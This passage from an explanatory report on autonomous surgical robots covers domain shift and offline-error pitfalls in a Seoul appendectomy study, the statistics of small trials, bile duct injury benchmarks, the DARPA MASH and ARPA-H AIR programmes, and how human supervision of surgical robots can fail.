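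The team attributes the failure to domain shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The endoscope images during deployment differed enough from the training images to make the predictor useless. Software that recognises surgical phases has had the same problem when moved from one hospital to another.

The robot performs much worse when it is given the wrong phase. In the team's simulator, the chosen policy completed the whole approach to the appendix in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, and in 25% when it relied on a predictor trained on demonstration video. The surgeon's keypress was thus a large part of why the robot worked, but the case for autonomous surgery is strongest where no surgeon is available to press the key.

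The predictor had a smaller role in the live rabbits. It still estimated how much of the current phase had passed and how soon the next would begin, and the policy received both numbers. Either these estimates were more accurate than the phase estimates or the policy did not depend on them much, and three operations are too few to determine which.

Training on cadavers also helped little with live animals. The team trained the policy on the live-animal recordings twice, once from scratch and once starting from the version trained on cadavers. With all the live recordings, both versions passed the same acceptance checks and had almost identical prediction errors. The cadaver training clearly reduced the error only when the team used a quarter of the live data.

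The team concludes that a policy for use on live tissue has to be trained on live tissue. The evidence suggests this, but the cadaver recordings were also made with an older sensor unit and a different cutting instrument, so living tissue was not the only difference. If the conclusion holds, SRT-H would need further training before use on live tissue, because it was trained entirely on excised organs.

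### Five conditions for firing the current

A badly placed grasp can often be repeated, while a burn is permanent. The team therefore did not let the policy switch on the current directly. The software fired it only when all of these conditions held:

- the policy's output for electrosurgery was above a set threshold
- the policy had made the request twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
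- the system was armed
- the operator's interlock permitted firing

The threshold and the repeated request filter out stray signals. Requiring closed jaws keeps an open, energized instrument from burning whatever it touches, and the interlock gives a person a veto.

None of the five conditions depends on what is between the jaws. A policy that closed the jaws on a loop of bowel would pass as easily as one that closed them on the appendix. Only the policy's aim and the surgeon watching the screen protect against that mistake.

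The team reports that the jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while the policy was firing. But a software rule prevented firing with the jaws open, so the readings show that the rule worked and give little evidence of what the policy had learned.

A more informative safety measurement is how far the instrument shaft strayed from its pivot point. Keyhole instruments pass through a trocar, a tube in the abdominal wall, and should pivot there without dragging the wall sideways. Under the policy's control, the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm, against a limit of 5 mm for stopping the robot. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering the arms. People were doing different work, so the comparison is not quite fair to them, but the policy clearly caused little sideways pull on the abdominal wall.

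### Better predictions, more dangerous movements

The study's most useful finding for judging such robots comes from the simulator. Engineers commonly check a policy by its offline error, the average gap between its predicted movements and the demonstrator's on recordings not used in its training. This check needs neither a robot nor an animal.

To compare offline error with behaviour, the Seoul team built a simulated rabbit abdomen from depth images of a cadaver and ran 31 policy designs in it, 16 times each. A run counted as a violation if the instrument shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its pivot, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor of the model.

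In one set of comparisons, the designs differed only in the amount of retraining given to DINOv3, a general-purpose image network that processed the policy's visual input. The network is a stack of layers called blocks.

| Blocks retrained on surgical data | Offline error | Runs with a violation | Runs that completed the approach safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
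| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Offline error fell with each additional block, but violations rose from 6% of runs to 69%, so a team that chose among the five policies by offline error would have picked the most dangerous one.

A likely reason is that an offline test always starts from a situation that a competent surgeon created, so it never shows what the policy does after its own mistake, when errors can compound. A network with more freedom to adapt may also fit details peculiar to the recordings, which don't help once the view changes.

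Timing errors in the recordings had a similar effect. Readings from the tilt and rotation sensors arrived about 25 milliseconds late, and those from the depth sensor about a third of a second late. When the team trained the policy without correcting for this, the offline error improved slightly, from 0.148 to 0.138, but successful lifts of the appendix in the simulator fell from 81% of runs to 19%. The recordings used for checking presumably had the same timing fault as those used for training, so the policy scored well by reproducing it.

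These numbers are tentative. Each design was run only 16 times, and the team did not fit the stiffness of the simulated tissue to a real specimen. The design with no retraining looked safest partly because it did so little, never closing its jaws on tissue, so the team instead selected designs by how often they completed the approach without a violation. The best of the 31 designs probably benefited from luck, so its true rate may be below 81%.

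Still, the gap between 6% and 69% is too large to be due to chance. Good accuracy on recorded operations is not evidence that a surgical robot is safe.

The team therefore changed its method. Before using the policy in live animals, it set pass marks for the most important events and tested the policy on unseen recordings. The policy had to detect every closing of the jaws, with a wrongful firing rate of at most 5% and a missed firing rate of at most 30%. The rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The much stricter limit on wrongful firing makes sense because a robot that fails to cut can try again.

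### What three, four or eight operations can prove

Small experiments can readily show that something is possible. Before the Seoul study, it was unclear whether a policy that had learned only from a surgeon's hand-held instruments could complete these four phases in a living animal, and one success would have answered that question. Small experiments can also expose large faults, as happened with the phase predictor, but they provide very poor evidence that failures are rare.

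Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each operation. The chance that it gets through n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a failure rate remains plausible as long as it would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Operations in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
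|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

SRT-H's eight successes on eight excised gallbladders are therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost one time in three. The most likely failure rate given the data alone is zero, but the experiment cannot rule out a rate no hospital would accept. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 attempts if one of them fails.

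For three successes in four attempts, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval for the true success rate of about 19% to 99%. The Wilson method, which the Seoul team uses for its simulator results, gives a narrower interval of 30% to 95%. By either method, the results are consistent with a robot that usually fails and with one that almost never does. Excluding the fourth rabbit, on the grounds that the policy never got to act, leaves three successes in three attempts, which is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

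Firstpost, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that a surgical robot called Toumai carried out nearly all of an operation on a live pig in December 2025, including clamping and cutting the bile duct. The robot, made by the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, reportedly completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself on the rest. A live pig breathes and bleeds, so this would be a harder test than SRT-H's if the account is accurate. But the account is a company's report of one animal, and one success is compatible with nearly any failure rate.

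The calculation also assumes that the operations are independent and that they resemble future ones. The rabbits shared a surgeon, a laboratory and a day. If something that day helped the robot, such as good lighting or a well-calibrated arm, it helped in every operation, and the real uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. More operations of the same kind would not fix this, because even a thousand successes on healthy rabbits would show only how often the robot fails on healthy rabbits.

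### How safe human surgeons are

Gallbladder surgery is a good comparison because researchers have counted its worst common mistake in very large numbers of patients. The main bile duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine and runs close to the gallbladder's own duct. A surgeon who clips or cuts the main duct by mistake can leave the patient needing major reconstruction.

*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) covers 737,908 older patients in Medicare, the United States public insurance programme. It counts only injuries that surgeons had to repair by reconnecting the bile duct to the intestine within a year. The rate was 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after surgery with a teleoperated robot.

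The higher figure for robots is disputed. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, cites later series of more than 4,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons, with major injuries in 0.0% to 0.1%. Inexperience may explain much of the difference. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that surgeons need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. In its Medicare data, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten. All these figures are for robots that surgeons steer.

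A robot would need about 1,300 operations in a row without such an injury to show, with the same 95% confidence, that its rate is below 0.23%. A trial would need roughly 3,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even a threefold difference in rates, 0.23% versus 0.72%.

The eight gallbladders in the SRT-H experiment do not count toward this total, because people had exposed the two tubes before the robot started. Surgeons mostly injure the bile duct when they mistake it for the gallbladder's duct, in tissue where the two are hard to tell apart. Repeating the experiment 1,300 times would therefore provide almost no evidence about bile duct injury.

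### What healthy animals leave out

Human surgeons also do worse when the patient is sicker. Mullens and colleagues divided their patients into three groups by predicted risk, and the injury rate in ordinary keyhole surgery rose from 0.15% in the lowest group to 0.33% in the highest. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a narrative review, reports major bile duct injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. If surgeons who have seen hundreds of inflamed gallbladders make this mistake three times as often in emergencies, a policy trained on none would probably do worse in emergencies too, though we don't know by how much.

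Inflammation changes almost everything the policy relies on. An inflamed appendix is swollen and discoloured, may tear when an instrument grips it, and may already have burst. The Seoul policy learned from healthy tissue how far to lift and how long to apply the current, and nothing in its training would make it pull more gently on an inflamed appendix.

Adhesions are bands of scar tissue that tie organs together after an earlier operation or infection. A surgeon has to cut through them before the appendix can move, which requires telling scar from bowel. None of the policy's four phases includes this step, so if the appendix were stuck to something else, the policy would presumably lift both.

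When there is heavy bleeding, a surgeon has to abandon the plan, find the source and stop the bleeding. A policy trained only to move from grasping to cutting has not learned to do this, and because its phases run in one direction, it cannot return to an earlier one.

Unusual anatomy poses a different problem, because the policy may fail to detect it. SRT-H was trained only on normal organs, so it might treat an artery that crosses the duct as whichever structure in its training data is most similar.

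These conditions are all cases of domain shift, and even a small shift can cause failure. The phase predictor failed in healthy rabbits, on the operation it had trained for, because the images looked different from its training images. Disease and blood would alter them far more. A team could test some of this by operating on animals with deliberate injuries or infections, or by keeping the difficult organs instead of excluding them. The success rate would almost certainly be lower, but much more informative.

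### What should come before use in patients

*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why the fixed series of trials used for new drugs fits surgery badly. The result of an operation depends on the skill of the surgeon and team, developers keep modifying the device while they test it, and surgeons and patients often prefer one treatment too strongly to let it be assigned at random. Researchers therefore created IDEAL, a staged framework for surgical innovations whose name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study.

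Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a United States society of keyhole surgeons, set out how the stages would apply to robots that use AI:

- **Stage 0, before any patient.** Developers examine the AI components separately, then test the system in simulators.
- **Stages 1 and 2a, first patients.** A small number of people receive the treatment, and the team reports the results under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical tests of AI systems that support decisions.
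- **Stage 2b, exploration.** Several hospitals follow a larger group of patients and agree on which patients and outcomes a trial should examine.
- **Stage 3, assessment.** A randomised trial compares the robot with a suitable alternative.
- **Stage 4, long-term study.** Hospitals monitor results after the robot has come into wide use.

The Seoul study belongs to stage 0, as do the video simulators of Zbinden and colleagues, which tend to make the policy look better than it is. Stage 0 is meant to find faults such as the relation between offline error and violations.

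Stage 1 involves fewer than ten highly selected patients, according to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. This protects them, but it also makes the trial less like emergency use. The safest first patient for an appendectomy robot would be stable, with normal anatomy and a surgeon ready at the table, and would have little in common with someone bleeding in a place without a surgeon. Testing would have to move gradually from the first kind of patient to the second through stages 2b and 3, with enough difficult cases at each point to reveal a problem.

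For autonomous systems, Guzman and colleagues ask for trials in several phases, an analysis of how the device fails, and proof that it is not inferior to existing care. They also want automatic shutdown triggers and trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. A tool that recognises gallbladder anatomy, for example, should reduce bile duct injuries as well as score well on images. They don't specify a minimum number of procedures. Based on the arithmetic above, matching surgeons on rare injuries would probably take thousands of procedures to show, although far fewer could be enough for a robot meant for patients who would otherwise die untreated.

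A learned policy's success count applies only to the version tested, because retraining can change how the policy behaves even when its offline error falls. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* stresses that developers should document changes to a device openly from the earliest stages. For a learned policy, that record would have to include each retraining, and someone would have to decide how many of the old tests to repeat.

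Even most robots that surgeons steer fall well short of the evaluation the framework calls for. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found published evaluations of most platforms only up to stage 2b. Only Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, had results from every stage, after more than twenty years.

### Has anyone tried a learned policy on a person?

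No learned policy appears to have moved the instruments through a surgical step in a human trial. Nordqvist (2026) wrote in September, in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, that surgeons still control the operation in today's hospitals. MedBot has said its system is not approved for human use and needs further validation, according to Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck*.

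Some robot-assisted operations on people could be mistaken for autonomous surgery. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes a trial in which ten patients received new lenses with a robot called Polaris. The surgeon, Uday Devgan, sat at the controls. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* adds that AI analyses images of the eye to identify tissue and guide the robot's arms, and that better models are meant to allow more automation later.

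In April 2026 surgeons in Virginia used a system that its makers call an autopilot, which continuously tracks the patient's vertebrae. BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026) presents its use as a world first. Robots have long worked on bone by following a plan. Tracking the bone more closely makes that safer, but doing so does not require a policy trained to perform surgery.

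## The emergency operations chosen for automation: internal bleeding and stroke

Surgeons already use robots in some emergencies, but they steer the robots themselves and choose the patients carefully. *Robotic surgery in emergency setting* (de’Angelis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), written for the World Society of Emergency Surgery, searched for all studies of robots in emergency general surgery published up to June 2021 and found ten, with 279 patients in all. Nearly half of the patients had a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and most of the rest had gallbladder disease or a hernia of the abdominal wall. One patient had a bleeding tumour of the colon, but no study dealt with bleeding from an injury.

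The evidence was too thin for firm recommendations, so the society's experts voted on six statements of opinion. All agreed that emergency robotic surgery depends on an experienced surgeon, a suitably equipped operating room and trained nurses. Almost 95% agreed that surgeons should consider it only for carefully selected, stable patients. One reason is that surgeons inflate the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room for keyhole instruments. This raises abdominal pressure and the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which a patient in shock may not tolerate. Setting up the robot also takes time, especially for an unpractised team.

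About 83% of the experts worked in hospitals that had a surgical robot, but 44% could not use it for emergencies at all, and another 13% could use it only during the day. De’Angelis and colleagues offered the statements as a preliminary guide that they would revise as evidence came in, and announced plans for a registry of emergency cases.

The two United States programmes are meant for patients whom this advice would mostly exclude. A soldier bleeding into the abdomen is not stable, and the bleeding programme is designed for use where no surgeon is present. The stroke programme is meant for hospitals without a specialist in the procedure.

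### Internal bleeding: the MASH programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the United States military, runs the bleeding programme, Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH). It addresses non-compressible torso hemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the trunk that a medic cannot stop with a tourniquet or by pressing on the body. According to DARPA's call for applications, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), 24% of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable, and this kind of bleeding contributed to 60% of those, or about one in seven of all battlefield deaths.

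A medic can do little for a patient with internal bleeding except replace lost blood. Someone with advanced training can block the aorta, the main artery of the trunk, from the inside, but after about 90 minutes the organs beyond the blockage may not recover. Portable ultrasound can show blood in the abdomen but not where it comes from. Without a hospital scanner, a surgeon has to open the body to find the source. The surgeon then performs damage control surgery, which stops the bleeding and leaves other repairs for later.

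The Pentagon has tried to automate battlefield care before. It awarded two universities more than $7.2 million to develop a system that would fit in a backpack and stabilize injured soldiers in remote places, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pitt, CMU Receive Department of Defense Contracts To Create Autonomous Robotic Trauma* (2019). MASH has a less ambitious size goal. Its teams build a laboratory machine that only has to travel to the government's test site twice, and they finish by designing a portable version on paper.

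MASH has about $32.4 million for several teams and lasts 36 months, 24 in the first phase and 12 in the second. The teams test on large animals because DARPA excludes research on people. They must start from an existing robot that a regulator has approved for some kind of surgery, or that is on its way to approval. DARPA also will not pay for new instruments or sensors, so most of the new work is software.

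DARPA also narrows the medical problem. The robot works in the abdomen and pelvis but not in the chest. Teams may assume that someone has already gained access to the body, through either a tube in a blood vessel or ports in the abdominal wall. The robot doesn't have to deal with torn bowel, whose contents can cause a fatal infection. DARPA considers patients who would bleed to death in under 30 minutes to be beyond the system's help.

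These limits are reasonable for a three-year programme, but treating a real casualty would also require solving the excluded problems. Getting a tube into an artery is hardest when blood pressure is very low, because the pulse is faint and the vessels have narrowed. A government team will study what equipment and training a medic would need to insert the tube.

DARPA accepts only proposals for level 5 autonomy on the scale of Lee and colleagues. *MASH* (2025), DARPA's web page of answers to applicants' questions, sets out how the system and the medic who is present divide the work. The medic can position the robot, change its tools, move a sensor over the body and tell the system where the wound is. The system must locate the bleed, choose the treatment and decide whether to treat at all. No robot the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023 exceeded level 3, so the programme requires an advance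 of two levels, on a task that Nagy and Haidegger use as their example of the hardest kind.

DARPA divides this task into stages with separate targets. All the figures in this table are goals.

| Stage | Target for the first phase | Target for the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | More than 90% of positive results and more than 90% of negative results are correct | More than 95% of each are correct |
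| Localize | The system names the right vessel or organ region more than 90% of the time and places the bleed to within 1 cm, in under an hour | No separate target |
| Reach | The robot moves its tool to every key region in under an hour | No separate target |
| Stop | The tool stops bleeding after a person has positioned it | The system finds and stops the bleeding within an hour, and blood loss stays below 30% of the total for 48 hours |

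### Deciding whether to treat

The system first has to determine whether the patient is bleeding. DARPA measures how well it does this by its positive predictive value, the share of patients with a positive result who are bleeding, and its negative predictive value, the share of patients with a negative result who are not. Both values depend on the mix of patients as well as on the detector.

According to DARPA, more than 10% of the patients the United States military evacuated for suspected torso bleeding in its recent wars had none. Suppose that medics bring 1,000 suspected cases to a robot, that 900 of them are bleeding, and that the system detects 95% of bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the patients without one (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity figures are invented for illustration. The last column of the table applies the same detector to a group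 in which only half the patients are bleeding.

| | 900 of 1,000 bleeding | 500 of 1,000 bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds detected | 855 | 475 |
| Bleeds missed | 45 | 25 |
| Needless interventions | 10 | 50 |
| Patients correctly cleared | 90 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.7% | 94.7% |

The detector would meet both first-phase targets in the evenly split group. In the group that resembles a battlefield, it would clear 135 patients, but 45 of them, one in three, would be bleeding. These misses are especially serious because DARPA hopes that a negative result could send a soldier back to duty. To reach a negative predictive value of 95% in that group with the same specificity, the system could miss at most four of the 900 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 99.5%.

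DARPA will include some animals without a bleed in the final tests. The proportion it chooses could determine whether a system passes, so a published predictive value would mean little unless DARPA also reported that proportion.

The medic could also skip detection and have the robot treat everyone. In the battlefield group, that would miss no bleeds but cause 100 needless interventions, while the detector in the example causes 10 and misses 45 bleeds. If treatment works, using the detector is better only if missing a bleed is less than twice as bad as intervening needlessly. Missing a bleed that may kill is almost certainly much worse than that. Treating everyone is still a poor plan, since robots and medics would be scarce and the robot needs a target to aim at. But when most suspected patients are bleeding, a detector has to be extremely accurate to improve on the medic's suspicion.

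Designers can usually make the system miss fewer bleeds by requiring less evidence before it reports one, but it will then report more bleeds that aren't there. A surgeon weighs these two errors for each patient, knowing how much blood is in stock and how long the evacuation will take. Because MASH leaves the decision to the system, someone has to set the required level of evidence in advance or write a rule for adjusting it.

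Proving that a detector is good enough will take many tests. By the method used earlier for runs of successful operations, it would take 59 correct negative results in a row to show with 95% confidence that more than 95% of the detector's negative results are correct. DARPA plans to use a limited number of large animals at its own test site and to combine those results with the teams' tests, which will include simulations and physical models. Some of the evidence about detection will therefore probably come from simulated bleeds rather than bleeds in animals.

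### Finding the source

After detecting a bleed, the system must still locate it before acting. DARPA considers localization harder than detection and gives teams 18 months to demonstrate it, compared with 12 for detection. Adam Willis, the physician and officer who manages MASH, says "the real challenge is finding that bleed." The programme is based on the premise that sensors can pick up signals from bleeding without a direct view of the wound. Teams may use sensors inside or outside the body, along with dyes that make blood flow easier to see.

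The system has to identify the damaged vessel or organ region from a fixed list and locate the bleed to within 1 cm. Any error has to be upstream of the true site, because blocking an artery cuts off the blood feeding a hole only if the block is upstream of it. Blocking the artery too far upstream also does harm, because healthy tissue then loses its blood supply.

Errors in localization add to errors in detection. In the battlefield example, the system detects 855 bleeds. If it locates 90% of these correctly, it sends the robot to the wrong place in about 86 patients, nearly twice as many as the 45 it missed. The robot goes to the right place in only about 770 of the 900 bleeding patients. Patients with several injuries would do worse, because the system has to locate every bleed.

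DARPA will test systems only on bleeds from the list, and tells applicants that a system need not give any particular result for a bleed elsewhere. This makes the tests fair to the teams, but a medic in the field cannot know beforehand whether a bleed is on the list, so the system could perform worse in use than in the tests.

In most experiments with autonomous surgical robots, a person has found the tissue before the robot starts. This was true even of STAR, which could follow its markers through blood.

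### Reaching the bleed and stopping it

Teams may send the robot through the blood vessels, the abdominal cavity or both. Inside the vessels, the robot would steer a catheter, a thin flexible tube, to the damaged branch and block the branch, for instance with a metal coil. In the abdominal cavity, it could clip the torn vessel, stitch it, seal it with heat or press on it.

DARPA expects the main difficulty inside the vessels to be interpreting the sensor signals quickly enough, and in the cavity to be moving safely among the organs. A camera-guided robot in the cavity would also need a clear view. Surgeons maintain one by suctioning blood away, and the robot or the medic would have to do the same while the wound kept bleeding into the cavity.

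Experimental robots have performed some of the actions that would come last in an operation to stop internal bleeding. SRT-H and the robot tested by Long and colleagues both clipped vessels, and the Seoul team's policy used electrosurgery, but none of them had to search for the source of a bleed.

In MASH, the treatment has to hold for 48 hours, long enough to evacuate the patient to a surgeon. This rules out blocking the aorta for the whole period, which would kill the organs it supplies, although a robot may block it briefly to allow time for a more precise treatment. DARPA also rejects drugs as the sole treatment and any method that requires the medic to watch the patient continuously afterwards. It prefers methods that act close to the wound or let blood keep flowing through the repaired vessel.

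The blood-loss limit makes speed important. In the test injury DARPA specifies, the animal loses about 20% of its blood in the first hour. If the robot takes the full hour to stop the bleeding, the animal can lose only another 10% over the next two days without exceeding the 30% limit. In an adult with five litres of blood, that 10% would be half a litre. A robot could also meet the one-hour target and still finish too late for some patients, because the programme covers injuries that kill in 45 minutes.

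The teams' targets do not include survival. A separate government study will examine how well animals survive for 48 hours after the robot's treatment when they receive blood, fluids and intensive care. DARPA studies survival separately because it wants to measure how well the robot stops bleeding, regardless of the animal's other care. This is a sensible way to test the robot, but an operation could meet the blood-loss target and still harm a patient, for example if the robot cut off the blood supply to part of the bowel and that part died.

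It is too early for results. SIGNAL Media reported that the first phase would begin in late spring or early summer 2026. On that schedule, teams will demonstrate detection around mid-2027 and undergo the final test of the whole sequence in spring 2029. Willis told the magazine that the milestones are meant to show teams are "moving towards that miracle". As of June 2026, DARPA's programme page did not name the selected teams.

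### Stroke: how thrombectomy works

In an ischemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to part of the brain. Drugs can dissolve some clots but often fail on those in the brain's large arteries. Doctors then try to remove the clot in a procedure called thrombectomy.

1. Scans show where the clot is and how much of the brain could still recover.
2. The doctor punctures an artery, usually in the groin or wrist, and inserts a short tube.
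3. Watching a live X-ray picture, called fluoroscopy, the doctor pushes and turns a thin guidewire through the arteries to the brain and slides catheters along it.
4. The doctor sucks the clot into a catheter, or opens a small mesh tube inside the clot and pulls both out together.
5. The doctor injects dye to check that blood is flowing again, and makes another attempt if it is not.
6. The doctor withdraws the instruments and closes the puncture.

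Threading a wire from the groin to a blocked artery in the brain looks easier to automate than surgery in a bleeding abdomen, because scans show the target in advance and the artery walls guide the instruments towards it. But the doctor's hand is about a metre from the tip of the wire. The wire bends and rubs against the artery walls, so a push or twist at the groin does not produce exactly the same movement in the brain. Too much force can tear the blocked artery and make it bleed.

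### What delay costs

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a United States health agency modelled on DARPA, runs the stroke programme, Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR). According to the programme's web page, *AIR*, only 12% of the 335,000 Americans eligible for thrombectomy each year receive it. ARPA-H blames a shortage of trained surgeons and distance, since more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform the procedure.

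When it announced the programme's contracts, ARPA-H estimated that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs. If the harm grows steadily, an hour's delay adds 234 days of disability (nearly eight months) and about $60,000. ARPA-H uses these averages to argue for its own programme. Individual patients vary widely, because some have other arteries that keep the threatened part of the brain alive for longer.

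Based on these figures, even a slow robot might help. Suppose transferring a patient to a specialist hospital takes two hours, and a robot at the local hospital needs an hour longer than the specialist would. The patient still gets treatment an hour sooner, provided the robot succeeds in opening the artery as often as the specialist and does no more damage. Slowness like STAR's would matter less in stroke than in a patient bleeding to death.

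Even a robot that steered the catheter perfectly would remove only one cause of delay. The local hospital would still have to recognise the stroke in time and have scans, an X-ray system and someone who can puncture the artery available day and night. If it lacked any of these, the gain would be smaller than the access figures suggest.

### Remote control comes first

A specialist can treat a distant patient by steering a robot remotely. The company Sentante demonstrated this on a human cadaver in the same month that ARPA-H launched AIR. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H launches program to fund autonomous stroke-treating robots* reports that an operator in Jacksonville, Florida, removed a clot from the cadaver at the University of Dundee in Scotland. The system is haptic, meaning that it reproduces the feel of the instruments for the operator.

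The cadaver test used teleoperation and showed that a specialist can steer the instruments and remove a clot from across an ocean. It could not measure how often the procedure would help or injure patients, because a cadaver's brain can't recover or have another stroke. Sentante planned to begin selling its system in 2026 for peripheral procedures, which treat arteries outside the heart and brain.

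AIR also begins with remote control. ARPA-H's *AIR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* asks teams to show teleoperation over a network as an early milestone. A wired connection is enough at first, but the robots eventually have to work over ordinary wireless networks. Teleoperation is also a useful starting point for autonomy, because people steering the robot can produce recordings for imitation learning, and the same connection could later let a specialist watch the robot or take over.

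### The AIR awards

ARPA-H chose seven teams, which will share up to $175.3 million over five years if they meet their milestones. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) dates the news to August 12, 2026. MedTech Dive gives the maximum awards for three teams, and Stanford Robotics Center's *SRC Faculty received ARPA-H award for AI-powered micro medical robot research* gives the maximum for a fourth.

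| Team | Planned work | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Healthineers | A robot built from adapted commercial parts, with X-ray guidance and navigation software based on physics and reinforcement learning | $31.1 million |
| Philips North America | A steerable catheter that bends under fluid pressure, with software trained by imitation learning | $33.7 million |
| Magnendo | A guidewire that the robot steers with a magnet | $32 million |
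| University of California, San Diego | A soft robot that reaches the brain by growing through the arteries | Not given |
| Kitware | A simulator for testing the four robots above | Not given |
| Stanford University | A magnetic microbot, with no wire attached, that shrinks clots and extracts them | $27.2 million |
| University of California, Berkeley | A crawling microbot that takes tissue samples from the sinuses and relieves pressure in the brain | Not given |

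Several of the designs aim to avoid steering a wire from a metre away. A magnet can turn the tip of Magnendo's guidewire directly, and Philips's catheter bends by itself. A robot that grows from its tip should rub less against the artery than one pushed from behind. Siemens stays closer to existing equipment and relies more on software. Part of the $175.3 million will go to the Berkeley microbot, which is not a stroke treatment.

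Kitware will provide a common test for the four robots. ARPA-H did not let any team lead both a robot project and the simulator project, or lead one and subcontract on the other, so that no team would evaluate its own work. Kitware will also make its data and software public. A neutral simulator prevents favouritism, but it can still overestimate or underestimate all four robots. The video simulator of Zbinden and colleagues, for example, overstated the success of every policy they tested. The teams will need to compare the simulator's predictions with physical tests, especially for the force that tears an artery.

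After 24 months, in about August 2028, the teams must demonstrate some autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model. After 60 months, in about August 2031, they must demonstrate fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. Neither target involves a living patient, so even if every team succeeds on time, trials in people would still be needed. Consent would make those trials harder, because a stroke can leave a patient unable to understand a request for it.

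Siemens cautions that its autonomous stroke robot is under development, is not on sale, and may never become available (DAIC, 2026).

### How autonomous the stroke robots are meant to be

Descriptions of how much these robots should do without human control differ. When ARPA-H launched AIR, it described robots that could do "parts or all" of a procedure, but also entire procedures without direct human input. HospiMedica's *Robotic System Aims to Expand Access to Stroke Thrombectomy* (2026) presents the Philips project as support for remote, supervised care. Stanford Robotics Center calls its microbot autonomous but also writes that surgeons will place and guide it.

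The difference affects which hospitals could use the robots. A robot supervised remotely by a specialist could still improve access, since one specialist could cover many hospitals without travelling, but only if that specialist is free when the robot is needed. An unsupervised robot would have to handle every complication by itself.

ARPA-H's rules for teams fall between the two. People may make the puncture into the artery and close it. Once the artery is open, the robot must work autonomously until it has withdrawn its instruments, and it must move the guidewire without human help. It must also be able to perform embolization (deliberately blocking a vessel), and must do so autonomously when this is the planned treatment.

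ARPA-H makes an exception and allows human input when the robot has to use embolization to deal with an emergency during a thrombectomy, such as a torn artery. The robot must then communicate clearly with the medical staff. Under the definitions of Lee and colleagues, a robot that depends on such help would be at level 4, not level 5. The exception is understandable, since a torn artery in the brain is among the most dangerous complications of the procedure. But the programme is meant for hospitals without a thrombectomy specialist, so the staff present may never have treated such a tear.

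## How human supervision works and where it fails

When an autonomous robot makes a mistake, its supervisor has to see the error, understand it, decide what to do, take control and repair the damage. Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder moves its clip applier towards the main bile duct, which it has misidentified as the gallbladder's own duct.

To see an error, the supervisor needs a clear view of the instrument and the tissue around it. The supervisor also needs to know the patient's blood pressure, which the endoscope does not show. Surgeons with their heads in a da Vinci console have to look up to see the patient's monitor, or two robotic arms colliding outside the body.

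This error is harder to understand than to see, because a clip applier approaching a tube looks normal. The supervisor has to know the anatomy and which tube the robot is aiming for. To decide what to do, the supervisor must then quickly estimate whether the robot will correct itself, as SRT-H often did, and how soon it will cause harm.

To take control, the supervisor needs working controls within reach and must know what each instrument is holding. If the robot has already clipped the duct, someone must remove the clip and check the duct. If the robot has cut the duct, repairing it takes a skilled surgeon and hours of work.

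A rescue fails if any of its five parts fails. A hypothetical supervisor who succeeded at each part 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Someone who is good at every part can therefore still be a weak safeguard.

### What each form of supervision can catch

| Form of supervision | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
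| Approving a plan in advance | A wrong target, or a path that runs through an organ | Anything that changes later, such as tissue that moves or starts to bleed |
| Approving each step | A clip applier around the wrong tube, or a cut before all the clips are in place | Errors during the movement that follows the approval |
| Continuous watching with a stop button | Slow, visible errors, such as a gripper drifting off target | Fast errors, and errors that look normal on the screen |
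| Remote supervision | The same errors as the form used, if the picture arrives in time | Anything that happens while the connection is down, or out of the camera's view |

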